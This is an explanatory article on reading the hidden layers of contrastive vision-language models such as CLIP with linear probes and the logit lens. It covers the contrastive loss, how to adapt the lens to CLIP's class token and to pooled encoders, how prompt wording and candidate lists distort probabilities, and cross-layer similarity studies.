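# Linear probing and the logit lens in contrastive vision-language models

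## Contrastive image-text models and two ways to read their hidden layers

A contrastive vision-language model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to represent a picture and its caption as similar lists of numbers. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). People can use such a model to search a photo collection by typing a phrase, or to sort pictures into categories by comparing each picture with the category names.

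Between input and output, each network computes a series of intermediate vectors called hidden states. No one assigns meanings to their entries in advance, so researchers commonly use two methods to find out what the hidden states contain. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labeled hidden states from one layer. The logit lens requires no training. It applies the step that turns the model's last hidden state into an output to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Both methods became common in work on language models before anyone tried them on CLIP. Information is "decodable" from a hidden state if a specified readout of this kind recovers it, whether or not the model uses that information.

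### The transformer layer and the residual stream

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, and so is the image encoder in the versions discussed here. Radford and colleagues also trained five versions that use a ResNet, an older type of image network. A transformer operates on a sequence of positions, each holding a vector of fixed length. A position starts from a token (a word or part of one) in the text encoder and from a small square of the picture in the image encoder.

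Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position, and the dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the second position's value flows to the first. Several heads perform this computation in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP block then processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by a learned matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

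Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state that enters the layer and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer adds. Apply the rule from the first layer to the last, and the final state turns out to be the starting vector plus the sum of all the additions. The blocks work on a rescaled copy of the stream. Layer normalisation gives this copy a mean of zero and a variance of one and then applies learned weights to its entries, while the stream itself goes on to the next block unscaled.

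### One image and one caption through CLIP

The CLIP model ViT-B/32 takes an image and a caption, such as a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach". Its image encoder receives the photograph at 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a seven-by-seven grid of squares, each 32 by 32 pixels. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each square into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a learned vector for the square's position in the grid. The resulting 49 vectors are the patch tokens. A fiftieth token, the class token, starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image.

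All fifty positions pass through twelve layers, in which any position can use information from any other. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the state of the class token. It normalises this state and multiplies it by a learned matrix, the final projection, which maps 768 numbers to 512. The patch tokens therefore affect the result only through the information that attention carries from them to the class token.

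CLIP's tokeniser converts the caption to lower case and splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, adding one marker before the first token and another after the last. Five words and two markers make seven positions, each with a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors also pass through twelve layers. In the text encoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Radford and colleagues chose this restriction so that they could still start from a pretrained language model or add next-word prediction as a second task, though they left both for later work. The closing marker, called the end-of-text token, comes last, so its state can depend on the whole caption. The encoder normalises that state and multiplies it by its own final projection.

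The outputs are an image vector and a text vector in the same 512-dimensional space, called the joint space. CLIP divides each vector by its length and then takes their dot product. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Larger versions have the same design. The layer counts and widths below come from Radford and colleagues, and the image size and patch size determine the number of positions.

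| Version | Image encoder | Image positions | Text encoder | Joint space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, width 768 | 50 | 12 layers, width 512 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, width 768 | 197 | 12 layers, width 512 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 layers, width 1,024 | 257 | 12 layers, width 768 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 24 layers, width 1,024 | 577 | 12 layers, width 768 | 768 |

Encoders have different numbers of layers, so layer 12 can be the end of one and the middle of another. Comparisons between encoders therefore need relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of its encoder's layers, from 0 to 1.

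### The contrastive loss on a batch of two

Radford and colleagues first trained an image network and a text transformer to predict an image's caption word by word. This model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occurred in the caption and ignored their order. Replacing prediction with matching images to captions made the simpler model another four times more efficient. CLIP therefore trains only on matching. Given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, the model has to pick out the $N$ true pairs among the $N \times N$ possible ones.

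Let $u_i$ be the normalised vector of image $i$, $v_j$ the normalised vector of caption $j$, and $s$ a positive number by which CLIP multiplies every cosine. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$, and the second the probability of choosing the right image for caption $i$. Suppose the batch contains the dog photograph, a photograph of a bus, and their captions, with these cosines (invented for the example):

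| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| bus photograph | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With $s = 10$, the scores for the dog photograph are 3 and 1, which gives its true caption a probability of 0.88. The scores for the bus photograph are 1.5 and 2.5, which gives its true caption a probability of 0.73. Down each column, the caption's own photograph has a probability of 0.82. The negative logarithms of these four probabilities are 0.13, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.20, and their mean, the loss, is 0.21. Chance would give a loss of 0.69.

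The loss would stay the same if all four cosines rose by 0.2, because it depends only on differences within a row or column. A true pair can therefore have a fairly low cosine, as long as the false pairs have lower ones. The scale $s$ magnifies these differences. At $s = 100$, the same four cosines would reduce the loss to about 0.00001. In CLIP, the scale is a learned parameter that started at about 14 and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

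### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe for networks that classify images. Let $h_k$ be the hidden state at layer $k$ and let there be $D$ classes. The probe is

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per class, $b$ is a vector of $D$ offsets, and the softmax turns the $D$ scores into probabilities that sum to one. To train it, a researcher runs labelled examples through the finished network, stores the hidden states of one layer, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The network's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting, and repeats the whole procedure with a fresh probe at the next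 layer. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local minimum for the procedure to get stuck in.

A probe's size causes more trouble. On the class token of ViT-B/32, a probe for 1,000 categories has 769,000 parameters, which is manageable. But some early layers in the networks that Alain and Bengio studied had millions of features. A probe that large can fit even random labels, and its accuracy is then meaningless. They recommended averaging the features over the image area or keeping a fixed random subset of them. Later researchers also compare a probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, which is called a control task.

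On ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first of sixteen residual blocks and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at nearly every step between. Processing cannot add information about the input, so Alain and Bengio explain the drop by saying that a probe measures how conveniently the information is arranged. The raw pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a lion, but no linear classifier can extract the answer from them. A good score also doesn't prove that training put the information there. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) note of their own probes in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that failing to find a pattern does not guarantee its absence, and that finding one does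 not show how the model uses it.

Early probing studies suggested that language models process surface features, grammar and meaning in that order, but later work has partly undermined this account. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in masked words. They placed surface features such as sentence length in its lower layers, grammatical features in the middle and semantic ones at the top. Tenney and colleagues found parts of speech earliest in BERT, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), although individual sentences often departed from this order. The results of Jawahar and colleagues show a clear decline in surface information, with accuracy on sentence length dropping from 96% at layer 3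 to 70% at layer 12. The boundary between grammar and meaning is much less clear, since the three grammatical tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both studies and found no conclusive support for separate stages. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 language models and could read inflection, such as tense and number, at every layer, while the identity of the word faded with depth. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared sentence vectors directly, without probes, and found meaning clearest in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3 and syntax prominent over a wider range. Overall, surface detail does tend to fade with depth and meaning to emerge later, but grammar overlaps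 with both.

### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, and its designer decides beforehand what to look for. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, avoided both by using a readout that the model already had. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next token of a text. Its largest version has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After the last layer GPT-2 normalises the state at each position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. The lens does the same with the state after layer 12, say, or layer 33:

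$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

As Belrose and colleagues point out, this amounts to setting everything that the remaining layers would add to zero.

The result was a readable list of candidate words at most depths. In some very early layers the top candidates were nonsense. Later layers gave words of a suitable kind, then increasingly good predictions, which often approached the final distribution well before the last layer. For a passage that began "GPT-3, an", early layers ranked "enormous" and "massive" highly. After "aut", an intermediate layer predicted the ending of "autoreceptor", while later layers predicted that of "autoregressive". By the middle of the network, the eventual top candidate usually ranked high already, even where it was not yet first.

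The candidates almost never resembled the input token, and nostalgebraist at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Readers objected that the measure behind this claim, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, changes depending on which distribution comes first. When measured from the input distribution, the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000 tokens. The evidence consists of layer-by-layer plots for a handful of passages, with no average over a large body of text.

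One of those passages also shows that the lens can miss information GPT-2 uses. The passage contains the words "when people say plasma" and later "when people say", after which GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma". The lens ranked that word low until the very last layers. GPT-2 must have carried some usable information about the word through the network, or it could not have copied it, but that information did not take the form of a prediction. nostalgebraist describes the lens as extracting some of the information in a hidden state, and there is probably more that token scores cannot show.

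### What the lens takes for granted

The method works on GPT-2 because of three properties that language models of this type have and that are easy to overlook.

GPT-2's unembedding matrix holds one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its fixed vocabulary. The logit lens therefore scores every hidden state against the same tokens, so the results from two layers or two sentences are directly comparable. The researcher does not have to choose which words to score.

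GPT-2 also learns to predict the next token at every position in a text, and the training loss compares each prediction with the token that follows. The readout is therefore fitted to the final states at all positions, and at any position a researcher can compare the lens's predictions from earlier layers with the model's final prediction.

Finally, the layers have to use roughly the same coordinates, so that a direction in the residual stream which favours "dog" at the end also favours it halfway through. nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then return gibberish. He gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving a vector unchanged is easy to learn, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In some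 language models, these tendencies are too weak for the lens to work well. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top candidate in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. They also measured how the entries of the hidden states vary together in Pythia 12B, and found that this pattern differed more between layers that were further apart.

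## Building a logit lens for a model without a vocabulary

CLIP has no fixed vocabulary to score a hidden state against, and its loss trains the final readout at only one position per image and one per caption. Most vision transformers for image classification also read out a single position, but they score it against a fixed list of labels, much as GPT-2 scores against a fixed vocabulary, so the logit lens works on them almost unchanged.

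### Classifiers with a fixed list of labels

Such a classifier ends with a class matrix $E$, which has one row per label. The model multiplies $E$ by the final state of the class token to get one logit per label, so the rows of $E$ do the work of GPT-2's unembedding vectors. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, multiplied the same matrix by states from every layer, at the patch tokens as well as the class token:

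$$p_i^{\ell} = E\,x_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. To measure how highly the correct label ranks, they used the score $r = 1 - k/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of labels and $k$ is the number that rank above the correct one. A score of 1 means the correct label ranks first.

They ran seven models on five random validation images per category, mostly from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines that separate the object from its background. In the last layer, the correct label came first at the following shares of patch tokens:

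| Model | Patch tokens with the correct label first |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% |
| Pretraining on cleaner ImageNet labels | 78.52% |
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR100 (100 labels) | 90.35% |
| Extra module that aligns all tokens with the labels | 79.64% |
| Averaging of patch tokens in place of a class token | 52.09% |

With 1,000 labels, chance accuracy is 0.1%. In an ordinary model, training applies $E$ only to the class token, so patch tokens need not take a form that can be decoded with $E$. The mean score still rose with depth for both kinds of token in all seven models, but scores varied more among patch tokens.

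The label decoded from a patch token does not always describe what the patch shows. In ViT-B/32, the correct label ranked first for 71.91% of patches on the object and 56.24% of those on the background. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the label still ranked first for 38.68% of background patches, presumably because the model had learned which surroundings go with which object. The labels also depend on attention between patches, since blocking it cut the overall rate from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token left the rate unchanged.

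In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), a post written with Neel Nanda, Joseph describes an "emoji logit lens". It feeds every patch token to the 1,000-label ImageNet head of a vision transformer and draws the top label as an emoji at the patch's place in the image. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the last layer yields cats over the cat and toilets over the toilet, which Joseph calls an emergent segmentation of the image. The labels change with depth, and the lens labels the cat as a dog just before block 9 and as a cat just before block 10. Her evidence is a handful of images, and the averages from Vilas and colleagues are a reason for caution about the segmentation, since the main object's label ranks first for more than half of their background patches.

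Joseph's lens also made mistakes, labelling some children "abaya" and the middle of a green apple "bagel". She attributes the biased label for the children partly to the head's list, which has only 1,000 names for everything a photograph might show. Even a perfect reading could be ambiguous, because a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and the lens can return only names on the list.

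Other researchers have read only the class token. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, explain that training applies the class matrix to no other token. They ran ViT-L/16 on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings of the 1,000 labels from layer to layer. The label ranked first at the final layer tended to settle into its rank earliest, then the label ranked second, and so on. This order does not prove learning, though, because they found a similar one in a GPT-2 model with random weights. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used the class-token lens to compare two versions of ViT-B/16 on blurred images. Among images whose correct label ranked first at some layer, the label reached that rank earlier in the version they had fine-tuned on blurred images.

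Vilas and colleagues also compared their method with linear probes, which they trained on ten images per category for each position and layer of ViT-B/32. At some inner layers the probes were generally more accurate than the lens. To test whether the scores predicted which patches the classifier needed, they removed patches in order of score and measured the model's accuracy. The probe scores did not significantly predict this, but an ordering based on $E$ did. The comparison is not quite even, because the $E$ ordering came from gradients rather than from the patches' own lens scores. These gradients estimate how much the class token would benefit from more attention to a patch.

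### From a classifier head to CLIP

Joseph's post demonstrated the logit lens on an ordinary vision transformer with an ImageNet head, and listed the same experiment on TinyCLIP, a small relative of CLIP, as an open problem. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, a study of models that feed image features into a language model, mistakenly credit the post with showing that CLIP's classifier head can act as a logit lens. CLIP has no classifier head like the ImageNet one, so a researcher has to make one out of text. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a paper on the software toolkit that the post introduced, write that vision transformers have no canonical dictionary and that their outputs typically need other decoding methods, such as cosine similarity.

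The lens follows from CLIP's own last steps, for which *From What to How* (2025), a study of CLIP's internal components, gives the equation. Let $h_\ell$ be the state of the class token after layer $\ell$, $W$ the final projection, and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ the text vectors of $K$ candidates, each of length 1. Then

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W, \qquad c_\ell(k) = \frac{z_\ell}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert}\cdot t_k, \qquad p_\ell(k) = \frac{e^{s\,c_\ell(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s\,c_\ell(j)}}$$

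where LN is the final layer normalisation and $s$ is CLIP's learned scale. The lens produces a cosine $c_\ell(k)$ for each candidate and, if the researcher wants them, probabilities $p_\ell(k)$. At the last layer the formula gives exactly CLIP's own output, which is an easy way to check an implementation.

CLIP trained this readout only at the class token. Before the first layer, the token holds the same learned vector for every image, so the lens always ranks the candidates identically. That ranking is a useful baseline because it shows which candidates the readout scores highly without any information from the image. The token then gathers information from the patches at every layer, which *Keep It SimPool* (2023), a paper on pooling in image networks, describes as iterative pooling. At layer 6, the lens reads only what the token has gathered in six layers, so it can miss an object that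 the patch tokens already represent but that attention has not yet carried over to the class token. One can also apply the formula to patch tokens, but this requires a further assumption because CLIP did not train the readout on them.

**The layer normalisation.** Written out, this step is

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the entries of the intermediate state itself, whereas CLIP learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for states from the last layer. Multiplying $h$ by a positive number leaves the result practically unchanged, so the lens does not react if the residual stream merely grows from layer to layer. The later division by $\lVert z_\ell\rVert$ is no substitute for this step, because it neither subtracts the mean nor applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

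The final projection maps a hidden state of ViT-B/32 from 768 dimensions to 512, so that it can be compared with a text vector. Radford and colleagues used a linear projection after noticing no difference in training efficiency between it and a nonlinear one. This linear map sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. The lens cannot show anything the normalised state holds along those directions, although a trained probe could use it.

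### Candidates, prompts and temperature

The candidate vectors always come from the complete text encoder, regardless of which image encoder layer the researcher is reading. Radford and colleagues describe a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates from descriptions of the classes. At the last layer, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as candidates, their best model classified 76.2% of images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. The lens applies this classifier to states from earlier layers of the image encoder.

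A list of texts is sometimes preferable even when a model has a vocabulary. Systems that pass image features to a language model have a vocabulary, so the ordinary logit lens works on them, but it may return a word fragment or a plausible next word instead of a description of the image. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares the image states in these systems with a large pool of text states taken from whole sentences, which lets researchers extend a match on the fragment "elf" to the full word "belfry". With CLIP, researchers can use whole words or captions from the start.

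The wording of a candidate affects its vector. If the text encoder receives only the word "crane", the input could mean the bird or the machine, and ImageNet contains both. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete. Single words are also rare among CLIP's training texts, which are usually full sentences. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone. More specific wording helped on other datasets, such as adding "a type of pet" for pets or putting quotation marks around text that the model has to recognise in an image.

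Averaging over 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) writes the common recipe as

$$t_k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} t_{kj}$$

where $t_{kj}$ is the text vector of class $k$ in template $j$, with length 1. The average is shorter than 1 unless all the vectors coincide, so a class whose vectors vary more from template to template ends up with a smaller dot product. Suppose that there are two templates, and that their vectors have a cosine of 0.98 for one class and 0.80 for another. The averages have lengths of 0.995 and 0.949. If a hidden state forms a cosine of 0.25 with each average, the dot products are 0.249 and 0.237, and at a scale of 100 this difference alone makes the first class about three times as probable as the second. To compare cosines, the researcher has to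 rescale each average to length 1.

The gains from better prompts were measured at the last layer, and the best wording there may not be the best halfway through the encoder. Choosing the prompts beforehand and keeping them fixed for all layers is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a change in the ranking might come from the text rather than the image state.

The scale $s$ is the reciprocal of the temperature, so CLIP's upper limit of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. At $s=100$, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a lead of 0.02 by 7.4. At CLIP's initial scale of about 14, a lead of 0.02 would give the better of two candidates a probability of only 0.57.

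Changing $s$ never changes the order of the candidates. But CLIP learned its value from the cosines at the last layer, and an earlier layer may produce a much narrower range. Two candidates whose cosines differ by 0.001 receive probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 at $s=100$, which suggests that the layer barely distinguishes them, even if the correct one ranks first for every image. One could fit a new scale for each layer, but then the lens would need training data.

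### How the candidate list changes the answer

Suppose that the class token at some layer has a cosine of 0.24 with "dog" and 0.22 with "cat", and that these are the only candidates. With a scale of 100 the scores are 24 and 22, and the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{24}}{e^{24}+e^{22}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 0.88$$

Now the researcher adds "puppy", which happens to have a cosine of 0.25. The same calculation gives

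$$\frac{e^{24}}{e^{24}+e^{22}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}+e^{1}} = 0.26$$

| Candidate | Cosine | Probability without "puppy" | Probability with "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| "cat" | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| "puppy" | 0.25 | not on the list | 0.71 |

The hidden state is the same in both cases, and "dog" is still 7.4 times as probable as "cat". The probability of "dog" has dropped because a softmax makes the candidates' probabilities sum to 1, as though only one of them could be true, but a puppy is also a dog. A researcher who put Joseph's "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" and "animal" on one list would have the same problem.

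Unrelated candidates also affect the probabilities if there are enough of them. If we add 1,000 phrases with a cosine of 0.20 each to the original pair, "dog" still comes first, but its probability falls to 0.05. A low probability may therefore depend more on the length of the list than on the image.

Keeping the list fixed makes layers easier to compare, but the probabilities can still mislead. Suppose the only candidates are "dog" and "puppy", with cosines of 0.22 and 0.20 at one layer and 0.24 and 0.25 at a later one. The probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.27, although its cosine has risen. A plot of that probability would look as if the encoder had lost information about the dog, even though the state has moved closer to both descriptions.

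Ranks do not depend on $s$, and Lioubashevski and colleagues used them for their classifier, but ranks also depend on the list of candidates. Adding "puppy" to the list moves "dog" from first to second place. Second place out of three is a much weaker result than second place out of 1,000. The score that Vilas and colleagues use adjusts for the length of the list, giving 0.67 for second out of three and 0.999 for second out of 1,000, but it does not correct for how similar the candidates are. Even their 90.35% for the CIFAR100 model is not directly comparable with the figures for the ImageNet models, because the correct label was ranked against only 99 others.

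Raw cosines do not depend on the candidate list, but a value such as 0.24 means little by itself because CLIP's loss depends only on differences between cosines. If every candidate's cosine rises by 0.05 from one layer to the next, the image state has not become more dog-like relative to the alternatives. A report of lens results should therefore include the cosines, the ranks, the full candidate list, the prompts, and the scale used to compute any probabilities. Other researchers can then see whether "dog" ranked above "cat" or above a hundred breeds of dog, and can recompute the result for a different list.

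SigLIP, a contrastive model from Google, applies a sigmoid to the logits where CLIP applies a softmax, according to *ColPali* (2024), a paper on document retrieval. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, turns each logit $a$ into a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Adding "puppy" to the candidates would leave SigLIP's value for "dog" unchanged, although it could still push "dog" down the ranking.

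### Image encoders that pool at the end

Some image encoders have no class token to read at an intermediate layer. As *TextRegion* (2025), a paper on matching regions of an image with text, explains, SigLIP 2 and another model called Perception Encoder combine the patch tokens only in a final attention-pooling block. A learned query $q$ in that block assigns each patch a weight and adds up their value vectors:

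$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value vectors of patch $i$, and the formula omits the usual constant scaling and the division into heads. CLIP's ResNet versions are similar, except that the query depends on the average of the image features. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) shows that a linear projection into the joint space follows the pooling in the ResNets and the last block in the transformers.

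To build a lens for SigLIP 2, a researcher can pass all the patch states from layer $\ell$ through the pooling block and compare the result with the text vectors. Unlike CLIP's class-token lens, this method assumes that the pooling block can weight the patches correctly using states from earlier layers, although it was trained on states from the last layer. If earlier states have a different form, the block's query may give too much weight to the wrong patches, and the lens will return a poor answer even where the right patches contain the object.

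A researcher can also override the query's weighting of the patches. *TextRegion* does this at the last layer by masking out every patch outside a chosen region. It also computes all the keys from the average of the patch features, so every patch inside the region receives the same weight. If the region is a single patch, the formula above gives $a_i=1$ for any query. This method shows what the readout produces from the chosen patches, but not how much those patches contribute to the model's own image vector, because the model would have weighted them differently.

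These designs make it hard to compare depth curves between encoders. At layer 0, CLIP's class token contains nothing about the image, so the lens has to start at chance, while the pooled lens for SigLIP 2 already has access to every patch. An earlier rise in SigLIP 2 could mean that its patch tokens become readable sooner, or just that CLIP's class token needs several layers to collect what its patches contain. Reading patches in both encoders would remove part of this difference. *Keep It SimPool* describes CaiT, an intermediate design in which the class token gathers information only in the last couple of layers. A class-token lens for CaiT could cover only those layers.

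Plain averaging also allows a few confident patches to outweigh the rest. Vilas and colleagues got their lowest rate, 52.09%, from the model that averages its patch tokens, even though the last state of every patch directly affects that model's output. A linear readout gives the same result before or after averaging, so the image's logits are the averages of the patches' logits (if no normalisation comes in between). Suppose one patch has logits of 3 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", and another has 0 and 1. The averages are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model correctly answers "dog", although only half of its patches put "dog" first. Such cases may explain part of the low rate.

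### The text encoder

For captions, the lens takes the state of the end-of-text token at layer $\ell$ and applies the text encoder's final layer normalisation and final projection. As with the image lens, the output before the first layer carries no information about the input's content. The end-of-text state at that point depends only on the token's position, so it can reveal only the caption's length.

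The text encoder's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens is a poor candidate list for a logit lens because the encoder uses it only for input. Many language models use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, as Vilas and colleagues point out, and next-word training makes the final states fit that matrix. CLIP's loss doesn't train text states to resemble any token's input vector, so a high dot product with the vector for "dog" would have no established meaning.

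Images are the natural candidates, because CLIP's training compares each text vector with image vectors. The researcher runs a set of photographs through the full image encoder and ranks them by their cosine similarity to the intermediate text state. For the caption "a dog on a beach", the set might include dogs on beaches, dogs indoors and beaches without dogs. If an early layer ranks all the dog pictures above the beaches without dogs, and a later layer ranks the dogs on beaches first, the ranking has begun to reflect "beach" as well as "dog". This test needs several pictures of each kind, because individual photographs also differ in light, background and composition. The Diffusion Lens doesn't need a fixed set of images, because it uses an image generator to produce a picture from the intermediate text state.

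Candidate captions are easier to interpret than candidate pictures, and a researcher can change them one word at a time. But CLIP's loss has no term that compares two captions, so the learned scale $s$ does not apply to the cosines between them, and probabilities computed with it would be arbitrary. The ranking is still usable if the candidates share the same sentence pattern. Otherwise a caption may rank first because its wording resembles the input's, as "a dog on a bench" resembles "a dog on a beach", and not because it describes the same scene. The list should exclude the input caption, since its cosine at the last layer is always 1.

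## How well the final projection reads intermediate layers, and how to correct it

A logit lens for CLIP depends on two assumptions that training does not guarantee. Like the original lens, it works only if the intermediate layers share coordinates with the last one. Reading patch tokens as well as the class token also requires the final projection to work at positions where CLIP never applies it.

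### Similarity between layers

*Cascade-CLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder using centred kernel alignment, a measure that is high when inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Similarity fell gradually as the distance between layers grew, and shallow layers differed substantially from deep ones. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) found a sharp decline using SVCCA, a measure based on correlated directions in two layers. The decline was steeper in CLIP than in vision transformers trained on labelled images.

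Neither measure directly tests the lens's assumption. If a layer rotated all its vectors, both measures would stay the same, but the final projection would give meaningless results. High similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that the lens works. The lens could also work despite low similarity, because two layers could share a direction for "dog" and differ in most other respects.

Li and colleagues also tested combining features from different layers. They started from ZegCLIP, which compares the last layer's patch tokens with text vectors through a small trained decoder, and added features from intermediate layers to those of the last. They then tried a separate decoder for each group of layers. The scores below give the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. Categories are "seen" if they had pixel labels during training and "unseen" otherwise.

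| Method | COCO-Stuff, seen | COCO-Stuff, unseen | Pascal VOC, seen | Pascal VOC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (ZegCLIP) | 40.1 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 78.3 |
| Layers added together | 37.7 | 39.0 | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| Separate decoders (Cascade-CLIP) | 41.1 | 43.4 | 92.7 | 83.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adding the layers together disrupts the match between image features and text. The Pascal VOC results fit this explanation well. The decoder could learn to use the extra features for categories with labels, while the unseen categories depended on the existing match and lost 3.3 points. On COCO-Stuff, however, the seen categories lost more than the unseen ones, so the disrupted match probably doesn't fully explain the losses.

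### The untrained projection at every layer

*Mysteries of the Deep* comes closer to a direct test. Meza De la Jara and colleagues wanted to detect unfamiliar images, so they applied the untrained lens to every layer of CLIP's image encoder, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as candidates. They used the highest probability assigned to any category as a confidence score and checked whether ImageNet photographs scored higher than images from four other collections (one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures).

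In ViT-B/16, detection improved steadily with depth, and most of the models tested did best at or near the last layer. We would expect this if the final projection fits late states better than early ones. But detection only requires familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones, so it can succeed even if the highest-scoring category is always wrong.

In the same experiments, for example, the intermediate layers of CLIP's ResNet versions have the wrong dimensions for the final projection, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues put a fixed random matrix in between. The resulting category names must be more or less arbitrary, yet some early layers of the ResNet-50 version still improved detection.

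They also recorded how often two layers put the same category first. Broad ranges of layers agreed in CLIP's ViT-B models, but agreement was weaker in ViT-L/14 and SigLIP 2. Agreement is encouraging only if the shared answer depends on the image. If layers 3 and 4 both returned "jigsaw puzzle" for every photograph, they would agree 100% of the time but be right only on photographs of jigsaw puzzles, at most one category in a thousand. Researchers who use this measure should also report accuracy, or at least how many different categories come first.

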